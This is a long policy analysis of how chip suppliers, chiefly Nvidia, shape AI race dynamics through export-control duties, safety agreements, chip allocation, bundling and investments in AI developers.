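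This is close to a strategic model, because the cloud company's aims differ from the government's, it can choose between actions, and the government designs its rules in anticipation. The same description fits a chip supplier fairly well, since Nvidia also sets prices and selects customers, but here the supplier is one of the "other firms" whose hardware the cloud companies use. How well a supplier would enforce rules on its customers is a separate question, because it gives up physical possession of its chips when it sells them, while a cloud company keeps the chips its customers use.

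Heim and colleagues also discuss how the United States and its allies could bring other countries into the scheme by selling advanced chips only to those that adopt similar oversight. They warn that this could damage the American semiconductor industry, but treat the damage as a drawback for the government to weigh. A strategic model would also include what the companies that stood to lose those sales would do to prevent the loss. Heim and colleagues do recognise that technology companies can act for themselves in international politics. They describe how Microsoft proposed in 2017 that large technology companies stay neutral in cyber conflicts, as a kind of digital Switzerland, and then helped to defend Ukrainian government networks in 2022.

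### Who gets a seat in simulation games

A simulation game is a looser kind of model, in which people play governments and companies and a facilitator decides the results of their choices. Designers can include only a limited number of roles, so the roles they choose show which actors they expect to matter.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game usually had 8 to 12 participants. The standard game has four teams, which play the United States, China, a US technology company such as Microsoft or Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then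 resolves all the moves at once.

No chip supplier was among the standard teams, although players often fought over chips. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over TSMC's factories, mainly to gain compute. Compute became so important that the designers added a mechanism for it at a participant's request, but TSMC remained an asset for the teams to capture or lose. Disruptions to chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.

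The designers had tried other teams in the early, free-form games, but players who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had few actions available and rarely changed the outcome. This is the most direct evidence in these sources for leaving suppliers out, but it is weak. The paper does not say whether a chip supplier was among the roles they tried, and the free-form games had no fixed rules for compute, so a supplier would have had little to withhold. The same three people designed the games, ran them and wrote up the lessons, as they acknowledge, so the outcomes partly reflect what they already believed.

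Outside the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues do treat suppliers as able to make choices. They question whether Nvidia or AMD would continue selling chips in huge quantities if AI computation became extremely valuable, or would keep the hardware and charge for cloud use instead. A supplier that did this would compete with its largest customers. None of the four standard teams in the game could do this.

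Some game designers have considered making chip suppliers players. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a note from 2026, proposes a larger successor to The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's role-playing exercise for about 40 people. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and TSMC among the possible corporate players. But the note suggests that TSMC would probably be dull to play, since its only goals would be to make chips, perhaps expand abroad, and avoid destruction in a Chinese attack. TSMC might work better as a non-player faction, which the organisers run according to set rules. Chip fabrication would also be a resource in the game, slow to build, tied to particular places and very damaging to lose.

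The objection to TSMC is about entertainment, but it also makes sense as a modelling argument. If a company's goals are few and stable, an analyst can write down in advance how it will react and does not need a person, or a separate calculation, to choose for it. A non-player TSMC could still respond to events, for example by moving production abroad when the risk of war rises, but its responses would be predictable. Nvidia has more options and more conflicting goals, so its reactions are harder to script. Size alone does not justify making an actor a player in The Endgame. The original version included the European Union, but Phoenix removed it because its players reportedly had little to do.

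The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, runs its own exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, in which he played the AI. The only other players he introduces are the American president, the president's chief of staff and one person representing the whole "AI safety ecosystem". He does not identify the remaining roles, so it is unclear whether one of them was a chip supplier.

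### The complaint about passive suppliers

Some people in informal discussions of AI safety argue that governance researchers overlook the possibility that Nvidia might make a dramatic move of its own, because they treat the company only as something to regulate or to use in sanctions. If rivals can copy new algorithms within weeks and data gives nobody a lasting advantage, then compute decides who wins, and the company that designs the chips could demand a say in how the race ends or even try to lead it. Nvidia's enormous market value does not refute this argument, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and the company could use its position for other purposes.

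The complaint that researchers' models leave out chip suppliers as strategic actors is right about the race models but only partly right about the rest. Heim and colleagues give considerable thought to the interests of private companies, though they mean cloud companies, and at least one game designer would make Nvidia a player. The argument that the omission matters rests on more doubtful premises.

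One assumption is that Nvidia controls a stockpile of compute. Nvidia controls who gets its new chips, subject to the law and to what its own suppliers can produce, but the installed chips are mostly in the hands of a few large technology companies. If Nvidia stopped selling, its customers would keep the machines they had, and the effect would grow over months and years as they failed to get newer ones.

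Another premise is that Nvidia probably has backdoors into its chips, which are hidden ways to get past the owner's controls. If it could shut down or take over chips after selling them, it would have power over chips already installed as well as future shipments. The only support offered for this premise is a general claim about the history of chip makers. The argument also conflates backdoors, which are deliberate, with vulnerabilities, which are usually mistakes. A company may know of a flaw in its product without being able to use it against thousands of well-guarded data centres. This is too little evidence to model a supplier as able to shut down its customers' chips.

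Customers depend on a chip's designer after the sale in open and ordinary ways. Heim and colleagues mention that reading some of the measurements inside an accelerator may require a tool from its maker. Sastry and colleagues explore remote enforcement through hardware as one idea for policymakers. A supplier that built such a feature would gain power over chips it had already sold, and a model could then include that power.

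The remaining premise, that Nvidia is unconventional enough to do something unexpected, may be true but is of little use in a model because it doesn't rule out any action. To model Nvidia as a strategic actor, researchers have to specify what it wants and what it would therefore do. Nvidia also has a lot to lose from an erratic move, since its profits depend on customers' confidence that it will keep supplying chips.

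The argument's proponent has since conceded underestimating how far large customers had gone in designing their own chips. Because of those chips, Nvidia may capture less of the benefit from AI. That weakens the case for modelling Nvidia as a strategic actor, but it weakens the case for suppliers as a group much less, since Google's and Amazon's accelerators also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The proponent thinks researchers neglect the whole group, including the memory makers, but sees TSMC as a partial exception because several governments already treat it as a matter of national security.

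A more modest claim, which doesn't depend on backdoors or unpredictability, is that a supplier decides who gets new chips, at what price and with what features, and that these decisions could change who is ahead. This is enough to make the race models look incomplete, even if Nvidia has no grand plan.

### The case for leaving suppliers out

Researchers have good reasons to leave things out of their models. Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to refine theirs, such as unequal enmities and uncertain information about capability, but do not pursue them because the simple version already yields useful insights. Roussel and colleagues weigh possible additions to their model against the risk of making it more opaque and less widely applicable.

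Adding a chip supplier to a model as a strategic actor quickly increases the number of values an analyst has to choose. If two countries can each race or pause, there are four possible outcomes, and the analyst has to decide what each outcome is worth to each country, which makes eight values. If a supplier can also choose to sell to both countries, only to the first or only to the second, there are 12 outcomes and three parties, so the analyst needs 36 values. Twelve of those describe what the supplier wants, and there may be very little evidence for them. An analyst with enough freedom to choose these values can make the model produce almost any result, and a reader will struggle to tell which assumption is responsible.

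Larger games are also harder to interpret when played. Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. In races with three to five companies, the patterns of unsafe play differed between models, and the researchers do not attribute them to the number of competitors. If adding another player of the same kind has no clear effect in a game this simple, isolating the effect of adding a supplier with different goals and moves would be even harder.

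Leaving the supplier out also doesn't change a model's predictions if the supplier's behaviour follows from things already in the model. If it sells every chip it can get made to whoever pays most, within the law, then who gets the chips depends on the buyers' money and the government's rules. An analyst can build both into the capability gap, so giving the supplier choices would only add work. This simplification fails if the supplier favours a buyer for reasons other than price, or works to change the rules.

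Before building the larger model, an analyst can check whether this matters by varying the gap, Δ, over the range a supplier could plausibly cause and seeing whether the countries' choices change. They do change in the example from Roussel and colleagues, where a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. A mutual pause can hold when the countries are level but not when one trails by 0.2. If a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 1), both countries race in either case, and the analyst can leave the supplier out. Choosing the range is difficult because Δ is an abstract number that also includes research progress and GDP, and Roussel and colleagues do not say how many chips would move it by 0.2.

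## What do laws and official agreements require of chip suppliers?

Of the laws that bear on AI, only export controls place substantial duties on Nvidia for selling chips. AI safety laws and the voluntary commitments Nvidia has signed apply to companies that develop or use AI, so they cover Nvidia mainly because it also releases its own models.

### Export licences

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls. An exporter must determine whether a chip's performance puts it in a controlled class and, if so, get a licence before sending it to a restricted country. Restricted countries include China and others under an American arms embargo. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand in a rule in effect since 19 November 2026, citing the risk of chips being diverted. According to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS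 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries, but the exporter must report the sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

Many export rules depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. The regulations define knowledge to include being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. BIS guidance lets an exporter rely on what customers say unless there are red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. So Nvidia doesn't have to investigate every customer, but it can't ignore warning signs.

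Foundries must check the companies that send them designs. When TSMC makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that the United States has not approved or authorised, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless it can show otherwise. Under the November rule, TSMC has fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

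### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Until November, a Chinese company could often rent time on chips that nobody could lawfully ship to it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. The new rule narrows that position by requiring a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) says the aim is to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipment.

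"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800 and puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. This is low, since 760 H100s would need almost 20 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations if, as Heim and colleagues estimate, 60,000 of them would take 90 days.

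The threshold applies to a total, so a customer cannot avoid it by renting a larger number of slower chips, unless the chips are too slow for the controls to cover. Suppose an operator in Japan rents a Chinese developer 800 H100s, which total about 12.7 million units. The rule applies if the chips sit in one data centre, or in two that share work over a network as a unified whole. If the two sites are separate, each supplies about 6.3 million units and falls below the threshold. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on the method of adding up sites.

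If Nvidia knows about the Japanese operator's plan when it sells the chips, Nvidia needs a licence. If the operator finds its Chinese customer a year later, the operator needs the licence, because the rule also covers a change of use after the original export. Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government would rely on suppliers to enforce this penalty by withholding future chips.

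The new provision excludes high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, so memory makers are largely outside it. It also leaves some legal uncertainty about earlier deployments. Wiley takes the view in its alert that earlier controls did not bar this kind of remote access, while Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of those deployments.

A government can usually assert authority over its own companies' conduct abroad, so American officials could give American companies that operate data centres overseas orders about chips already installed. For other operators, the conditions attached to the chips matter more. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, and American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. This figure is rough because the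 data end in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment.

BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, which means it is already in force, but companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so a supplier that wants changes may have to persuade them as well as BIS.

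### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems or general-purpose models and put them on the market under their own names, and on deployers, which use AI systems in their work. Selling accelerators to a data centre does not make Nvidia a provider, because the Act does not class an accelerator as an AI system or a model.

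One clause of the Act, which does not yet apply, might cover some hardware. It requires companies that supply components for high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Act does not settle whether a processor counts as such a component. The argument that it does is plausible for a computing module built into a medical scanner, but weak for a data-centre chip used to train a model. Even on the broadest reading, the supplier would owe its customers information and technical access but could still choose its customers freely.

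Under the EU AI Act, a chip company that releases a general-purpose model has the same duties as any other provider. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties for models released under a free and open licence, unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

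This presumption probably already covers one of Nvidia's models, Nemotron-4 340B. According to the company's June 2024 technical report, the model has 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 9 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia could contest the presumption, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance.

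### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

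Nvidia far exceeds the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, but its Nemotron-4 340B model used less than a fifth of the compute that the law requires. So the model could make Nvidia a provider of a systemic-risk model under EU law, but it gives the company no duties as a frontier developer in California. Nvidia could take on those duties by training a larger model, but not by selling more chips. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also concerns developers of frontier models.

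California came closer to regulating hardware in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The governor vetoed it. President Biden's 2023 executive order also told companies that acquired very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Both measures put the duty on whoever held the chips, usually a cloud company. President Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office (O'Brien, 2026).

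That order, signed in June 2026, also gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order would apply to Nvidia as a developer if one of its models met the definition of a covered model.

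The federal government has also applied export law to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. A similar order would pose a different problem for Nvidia, since a company that publishes a model for anyone to download has no practical way to check each user's nationality. The June directive applied only to Anthropic, and the November rule removed a general export classification for model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. BIS had created that classification in January 2025 but decided not to enforce it.

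### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which later official statements list as SpaceX). "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The Accord sets out four layers of controls, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that the models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator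 assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

All four layers concern models. The controls are for companies "training and deploying frontier models", and they do not cover the design of accelerators, who buys them or what customers do with them. The preamble's broader statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" would include Nvidia's chips, but it only expresses a belief. Nvidia therefore signed as a developer of models.

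How much Nvidia promised, even as a model developer, depends on what counts as a frontier model. Its models have generally been smaller than the largest from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so it could argue that few of them qualify, but the administration has treated it like the other five companies. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, each company is also to announce how it will implement the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

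The commitments remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet the commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

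Nvidia also helped to bring the Accord about. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and discussed principles with Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before the lunch at the White House, where Huang helped to gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text. The sources are anonymous and do not identify which words were Huang's, so their accounts cannot show that he kept chips out of it. Zuckerberg might well have left chips out of an agreement about frontier models anyway.

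Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. AMD, Broadcom and TSMC did not sign either, so Nvidia is the only signatory whose main business is supplying chips. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, which gives Nvidia a say in the rules that five large users of accelerators will follow.

### Nvidia's earlier commitments

Nvidia made several promises to the Biden administration in September 2023, along with Adobe, IBM, Cohere, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, help people recognise AI-generated content and publish what their models could and could not do. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, many of these promises matched those that Meta, Google and OpenAI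 had made earlier.

Nvidia later joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including the high-bandwidth memory maker Samsung, had announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to decide in advance what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Nvidia has since published a framework for assessing its own models.

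The 2026 Accord adds a standing role for outside auditors and a board committee, and it now includes dates. It is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because none of its four layers commits a company to stop developing a model whose risks it cannot reduce. Nvidia made promises about models in all three agreements but none about whom it supplies, and Samsung did the same at Seoul.

### Decisions that no AI safety instrument covers

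Suppose two American AI developers each want 50,000 accelerators and Nvidia has only 50,000 to sell. No AI safety rule stops Nvidia from dividing them equally or selling them all to one developer, and none requires it to explain its choice. Export controls determine which foreign sales need a licence, but they do not set an order of priority among the American buyers Nvidia may lawfully supply.

US export rules and proposals have sometimes put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. In January 2026, BIS said it would consider licences for some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if the exporter could show, among other things, that the sales would not leave American customers short. In 2025, Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, but left it out of that year's defence legislation. Neither measure would affect which American developer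 came first.

No AI safety law or official agreement also requires Nvidia to consider a developer's precautions before investing in it, even if that developer buys Nvidia's chips. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its safety framework, but it doesn't require investors or suppliers to read it. Competition law may restrict some investments and sales terms, though for reasons that need not involve AI risks.

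Suppliers can also choose when to release a new chip. A developer may have to give the government early access to a covered model, but Nvidia can release an accelerator that makes much larger training runs affordable without a comparable review in the United States. Export controls may keep the new chip out of some countries, but they do not require Nvidia to consider how quickly its American customers could train more capable models.

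Lawmakers have a reasonable argument for regulating AI models rather than suppliers' decisions when the risks come from individual models. The same accelerator can run a weather forecast or train a chatbot, and the developer usually knows far more than the supplier about what a model can do. The argument doesn't cover risks from competition between developers. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a supplier could raise the risk of disaster by helping the runner-up catch up, even if every developer had published its framework and hired its auditor.

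The gap in the rules also limits what an analyst can predict by modelling Nvidia as a regulated party. The analyst can use such a model to examine whether Nvidia will obey the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. But no AI safety rule governs which American developer Nvidia supplies first, so the analyst has to take that allocation as given or model it as Nvidia's choice.

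## How can a supplier favour one AI developer over another?

A chip supplier can favour one AI developer over another by delivering chips to it sooner, giving it better terms, financing its growth or competing with its rivals. Nvidia has done most of these things in some form. Its choices have affected who gets compute, but no public case shows that they have changed which developer leads.

### Sharing out scarce chips

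The order in which a supplier serves its customers matters most in a shortage. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, executives said customers' forecasts implied that its sales would roughly double in the next fiscal year, but that it had only enough supply for growth of about 70 percent. They expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until that year ends in January 2028.

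If revenue is a fair guide to the number of chips, Nvidia would have about 170 for every 200 that customers wanted. It could give every customer 85 percent of its order, or fill half the orders completely and the rest at 70 percent. A developer whose order was only partly filled would then get 30 percent fewer chips than it ordered, while a rival of the same size could get its full order.

Nvidia has reportedly acknowledged that, when allocating chips, it favours the customers "most likely to use them quickly" (Bloomberg, quoted in Kirkwood, 2025, *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*). This makes economic sense, because accelerators lose value as newer ones come out and earn nothing until a developer has the building and electricity to run them. But Nvidia has to predict how soon each customer will be ready, which leaves it some discretion. It also influences who will be ready,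 because it now guarantees some customers' payments for sites and power, which can help them get ready sooner than developers without that backing.

Kirkwood reports that the US Justice Department sent Nvidia questionnaires in 2024, followed by a subpoena that September. Antitrust officials wanted to know whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to customers that used only its technology or bought its complete systems, and whether it penalised those that also bought from rivals. Nvidia said at the time that it had not received a subpoena, that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

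The officials' questions do not establish that Nvidia favours loyal customers. Delivery records could show whether a customer that also uses rival chips waits longer than an equally prepared customer that buys only from Nvidia. Nvidia does not publish these records, so outsiders can't tell whether it favours ready customers or loyal ones.

The clearest cases of early supply involve neoclouds, newer companies that buy accelerators and rent out the compute. Nvidia bought a stake in one of them, CoreWeave, in 2023. In February 2025, CoreWeave announced that it was the first cloud company to make Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems generally available, ahead of the much larger Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In August 2026, Nvidia said another neocloud, Nebius, would be the first to receive its Groq 3 LPX inference system.

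Nvidia has a motive for favouring neoclouds because, unlike the three largest cloud companies, they do not design chips that compete with its own. But neoclouds try to win business by installing new hardware quickly, so they would also do well under Nvidia's stated rule. According to Kirkwood, the French competition authority has raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

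Nvidia responds that it owns no cloud and is "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", where "sovereign" means a national AI project. But Nvidia could work with all of them and still supply some first when chips are short. Any cloud company supplied first passes the benefit on to the developers that rent from it.

### Prices, bundles and new products

A supplier can favour a customer by giving it more time to pay, which has the same effect as a discount. By July 2026, Nvidia was waiting an average of 60 days for customers to pay, partly because it had given certain customers with investment-grade credit more time to pay for large orders. In a hypothetical example, six extra months to pay for a $10 billion order would be worth about $300 million at an annual interest rate of 6 percent, equivalent to a 3 percent discount. Nvidia describes the frontier AI labs, which develop the most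 advanced models, as lacking investment-grade financing. Longer payment terms are therefore more likely to help a developer inside a rich company, such as Meta, than one that buys chips on its own credit.

A supplier can also charge customers different prices for the same chip by bundling, or selling several products together on better terms. In an invented example, a supplier sells a batch of accelerators for $100 million and the networking equipment to connect them for $20 million. A rival sells equally good networking equipment for $15 million. If the supplier takes 10 percent off the accelerators for customers who buy both, its bundle costs $110 million, while buying its accelerators and the rival's networking equipment costs $115 million. Most customers will take the bundle, even though its networking equipment costs more. A developer that has already built its own network pays $100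 million for accelerators that its competitor gets for $90 million.

Nvidia is in a good position to favour one developer over another. *Considering Nvidia's Partnerships Push in Bid for Dominance* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes how buying the networking company Mellanox, in a deal agreed in 2019, allowed Nvidia to move from selling chips to supplying nearly all the hardware in a data centre. Executives said on the August call that Nvidia could earn about $18 billion from each gigawatt of data centre with its Hopper generation of chips, and about $40 billion with the new Vera Rubin generation, which includes general-purpose processors, networking and Groq's chips. Better accelerators also account for some of the increase.

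Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that customers can still "mix and match" but that most companies lack the skills or the desire to do so. That explains well why a bank or a national AI project would buy a complete system, but it explains less about the largest AI developers, which have the skills. Officials have asked whether Nvidia gives better terms to buyers of complete systems, but there is no public evidence that any particular developer has paid more because it refused one.

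A supplier can also favour a developer by delivering new products to it first. Nvidia started shipping Vera Rubin systems in August 2026 and claims that they produce 30 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. Companies choose comparisons that flatter their products, but even if the gain in ordinary use were only a tenth of that, a developer short of electricity could triple its output by switching to the new systems. It would keep that advantage over a rival until the rival's systems arrived.

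Every major cloud company has ordered Vera Rubin, but Nvidia has not published its delivery schedule. Nvidia also sells Vera, the general-purpose processor in these systems, separately. It named Oracle's cloud business and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, among Vera's first recipients, followed by Amazon's cloud business. This gave one AI developer early access, though to a processor rather than an accelerator, and Nvidia did not explain its choice.

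### Investing in customers

The amount Nvidia says it will invest can differ greatly from what it eventually pays. *Nvidia’s Investment Boom*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, cites a *Financial Times* estimate from May 2026 that Nvidia had committed about $90 billion to investments and partnerships in the previous 16 months. This total includes promises as well as payments. For example, Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but reportedly cut this to $30 billion in March 2026.

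More recent figures separate what NVIDIA has paid from what it has promised. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports what the company spent up to 25 October and the guarantees and cloud commitments it had made by then. NVIDIA's quarterly filing (2026) gives the investments it still owed at the end of July.

| Nvidia's support | Amount | Paid or promised |
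|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies, nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion | Paid |
| Frontier AI labs, total by August 2026 | Nearly $50 billion | Paid |
| Further share purchases, as of July 2026 | $25 billion | Promised |
| Capacity at neoclouds, as of October 2026 | $32 billion | Promised |
| Credit guarantees, as of October 2026 | $118 billion | Due only if others fail to pay |

The rows overlap, so they don't add up to a meaningful total. webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) gives a larger figure for the investments Nvidia held in October. That figure includes increases in value as well as money paid. Nvidia recorded gains of $23.7 billion on the shares it holds in the first half of the fiscal year.

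Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025. Fortune's *nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in the same deal and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia's total investment in frontier labs exceeds the combined $30 billion for OpenAI and $10 billion for Anthropic by nearly $10 billion, but the total doesn't show how much each company has received.

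The size of Nvidia's stake in xAI, now part of SpaceX, is less clear. Fortune reported that Nvidia had invested $6 billion in xAI and $6.6 billion in OpenAI. Those figures match the totals of funding rounds that the two developers held in late 2024, so Nvidia probably contributed much less to each.

These investments can win customers. Kirkwood cites a report in The Information that Anthropic, which had mainly used Amazon's and Google's chips, would commit to using new Nvidia chips as part of the deal. Anthropic still uses Amazon's and Google's chips on a very large scale.

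The money a supplier spends on shares in a leading developer pays for little of the data centre capacity the developer needs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at about $60 billion. At that price, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia, about 12 gigawatts, would cost $720 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares would pay for half a gigawatt, or about 4 percent of the total.

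A guarantee may help OpenAI more. SoftBank-backed SB Energy is developing a campus in Ohio called PORTS-Pike, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. Lenders want to be confident that the tenant will pay, so Nvidia has agreed to cover certain lease and power payments if OpenAI fails to make them, up to a limit of $105 billion. Nvidia expects the guarantees to take effect as each of nine data centres opens, starting in fiscal 2029 (roughly calendar 2028). They end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. If the site is part of OpenAI's planned 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, the guarantee supports about a third of that total, and Nvidia may never have to pay anything.

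In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's compute, with limited exceptions. This condition greatly limits OpenAI's use there of Jalapeño, a chip it is designing. Nvidia is also providing credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts for another frontier lab, which it has not named. Its guarantees help particular developers expand and tie part of that expansion to Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia also invests widely. SOMO found that it joined 283 funding rounds for 241 companies between 2021 and 2025. Those companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, which reportedly also borrowed $830 million to buy more than 13,000 Nvidia chips. Cen and colleagues note a worry that deals at the top of the supply chain are creating "kingmakers". A supplier that backs most of the contenders is not choosing one winner, but it can still help some much more than others. The $30 billion for OpenAI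 is three times the most that Nvidia promised Anthropic.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products. The money can also pass through other companies. For instance, a supplier might invest in a developer that rents compute from a cloud company, which then buys the supplier's chips.

Suppose a supplier buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends the whole sum on the supplier's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, in line with Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent. The supplier records $10 billion in revenue. It has paid out $12.5 billion and received $10 billion, so it has spent $2.5 billion in cash and owns $10 billion of shares. (This ignores tax and other operating costs.)

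Whether this is a bargain depends on what would have happened without the investment. If the developer would have bought $6 billion of chips with other money, the deal adds only $4 billion in sales, worth $3 billion in profit, so the shares cost the supplier $7 billion. If the supplier is sold out and could have sold the same chips to someone else, the deal adds no sales, and the shares cost the full $10 billion.

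During a chip shortage, a supplier that invests in a developer can change who gets its chips without changing how many it sells. If the funded developer buys $10 billion of chips that would have gone to a rival, the supplier has moved compute from one developer to the other. Critics of such circular financing usually have a different worry, that it makes demand for AI look stronger than it is.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged on the August call that some people would call its support for AI labs circular financing. She said Nvidia disagrees because it considers the labs "once-in-a-generation companies" with proven technology and fast-growing use. Huang said his only regret was not investing more, and sooner. Kress also argued that the risk is limited because Nvidia's chips can go to other customers if a lab fails. Her argument is persuasive if one lab fails while the rest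 grow, but less so in a general slump, when few other customers would want the chips. Nvidia expects the labs it supports to account for about a quarter of its business next year. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, describes the company as "double exposed" because it would lose both sales and the value of its shares.

Nvidia has little reason to invest to secure demand for a year in which it cannot fill its orders, but more reason to do so for the years after. The Ohio data centres will start opening around the time the shortage could end, and they could then use several generations of Nvidia systems over 20 years. Nvidia can want to protect its later sales without caring whether OpenAI beats Anthropic, but OpenAI still gets the site.

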